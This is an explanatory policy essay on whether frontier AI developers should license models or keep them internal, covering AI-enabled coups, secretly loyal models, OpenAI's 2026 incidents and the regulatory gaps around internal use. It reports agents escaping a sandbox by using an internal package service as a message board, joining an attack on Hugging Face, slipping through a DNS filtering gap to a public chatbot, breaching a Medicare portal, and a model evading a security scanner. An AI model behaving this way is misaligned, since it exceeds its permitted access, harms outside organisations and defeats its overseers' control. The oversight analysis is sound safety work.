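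*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that developers extend their safety policies to internal use, test for scheming, restrict which employees can use a model and for what, and set up internal bodies to oversee this. It also proposes that they share selected information with governments and plan with them for emergencies. A developer could do all of this without selling the model. The report acknowledges that outsiders know little about how companies use AI internally, so it is better evidence of how the danger could arise than of how likely it is.

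Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a government. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- A head of state or company could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person.
- Someone inside a developer could train a model to serve them secretly, so that it stayed loyal to them after others had put it to use.
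- A few senior people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

Withholding the best models makes exclusive access more likely. But wide licensing could make a secret loyalty more dangerous, because an army, a police force and a tax office might all buy the same compromised model. Licensing therefore reduces the danger from exclusive access only if buyers have some way to check what they are buying.

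Davidson and colleagues call on developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several stakeholders. Developers could do this sharing without opening an API to everyone, for example by giving access to a legislature, a court and an independent auditor. That would make it harder for a president or a chief executive to gain a secret advantage. Their report also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would be impossible if developers refused to supply them.

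Concentrated power can do harm well short of a coup. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier and what research those people may do. His objection also applies to vetted access.

The power a developer gains from exclusive access to a model depends on how long that access lasts. A developer that holds a model back for three months of testing gains much less than one that never releases it, so reasons for delaying a release don't necessarily justify withholding the model permanently.

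### What happened inside OpenAI

The events of 2026 are a good test of whether an unreleased model is safe. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and relied on a sandbox, an environment without internet access, to contain them.

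*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The agents escaped through an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep them separate from one another, but they used the service as a message board and then to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

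The software service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day. Kahn reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July. It then paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, attributed its tighter controls to two developments, this incident and the early evidence about Astra.

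The new controls failed within about a month. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. Instead, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, relied on two assumptions: that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The first assumption was wrong, but the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes.

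A person began checking three minutes after the alert, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the company's current controls. A central system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

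That speed would matter a lot with many agents. If 10,000 agents each took one action a minute, they could take 1.5 million actions in two and a half hours but fewer than 6,000 in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and the slow part in September was deciding to give it. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by making its systems stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet.

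OpenAI has disclosed dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI also describes a model working for its own staff that openly stated it was taking steps to get around a security scanner. OpenAI paused internal use of that model and rebuilt its safeguards to judge whole sequences of actions, because each step could look harmless by itself.

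The table compares these incidents with the theft of access on Azure and asks whether each would have happened under a different arrangement.

| Incident | Where it began | If OpenAI only licensed its models | If OpenAI only used them internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Internal test | Could still have happened | Could still have happened |
| Questions to a public chatbot | Training | Could still have happened | Could still have happened |
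| Attempt to get round a scanner | Staff use | Could still have happened | Could still have happened |
| Leak of ChatGPT users' images | Internal agents | Less likely if other firms ran the apps and kept the images | No users, so no images to leak |
| Resale of stolen access on Azure | Licensed service | Could still have happened | Could not have happened |

Most of the incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents therefore had little to do with whether it sold the models. Every developer has to train and test a model, whether or not it later sells it. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

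Distribution could still have an indirect effect. A developer that sells its models may rush training to meet a release date, while one that keeps them internal may take less care because no customer will see the result. The incidents don't show which is worse, but they show that the fourth step of the case for withholding is false as a general rule.

Outsiders sometimes notice the effects of a model they can't use. In September, the research firm Transluce said it had found evidence of an OpenAI agent trying to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on the 19th and 20th of that month. OpenAI hadn't answered Kahn's questions about this when he published his report. Outsiders can find such traces only after an agent has reached the outside world.

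### Rules for models that nobody has released

Most AI rules apply when a company releases something. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that regulators require very little disclosure about internal use, even though staff may use a model with fewer restrictions and more privileged access than any customer, and for higher-stakes work. Internal use also lacks the public scrutiny that often pushes companies to fix visible problems.

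California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is a partial exception. It has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026, with its strictest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. But the law requires developers to publish a report on a new model only when they make it available to others.

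SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but defines them narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that sends a few questions to a chatbot probably meets neither condition, so OpenAI might not have had to disclose the September incident.

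The EU AI Act distinguishes between models that developers build into their own products and some models they use only internally. A developer that builds its own model into a product for sale in the EU has placed the model on the market, so the Act's duties apply even if the developer refuses to license it. According to the Act's preamble, these duties don't apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only helps to train its successor might fall within this exception, though a regulator could argue that it is essential to the product built on that successor.

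Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to assessing serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to guarding against a model that tries to copy itself out of their systems. These commitments are useful for models headed to market, but it is uncertain how much they help if a model never reaches it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* likewise finds that some existing rules could in theory cover internal use, but cites experts who see a possible loophole.

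In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. According to the framework, the company's own Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, went further by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Such a rule would cover a model whether or not anyone planned to sell it. As the September incident showed, though, a safety case depends on its assumptions, and a developer that writes its own may not question them enough.

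US federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. An executive order of 2 June stated that it created no mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Tech Trenches' *Dario Altman*. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. The companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

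Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must hire the auditors, so the auditors may be hired before anyone has decided what they will check. The most important question is whether auditors can examine a model that only employees use. The European Commission can demand the same access a developer's staff have, and an auditor with less would have to rely on what the developer chose to show.
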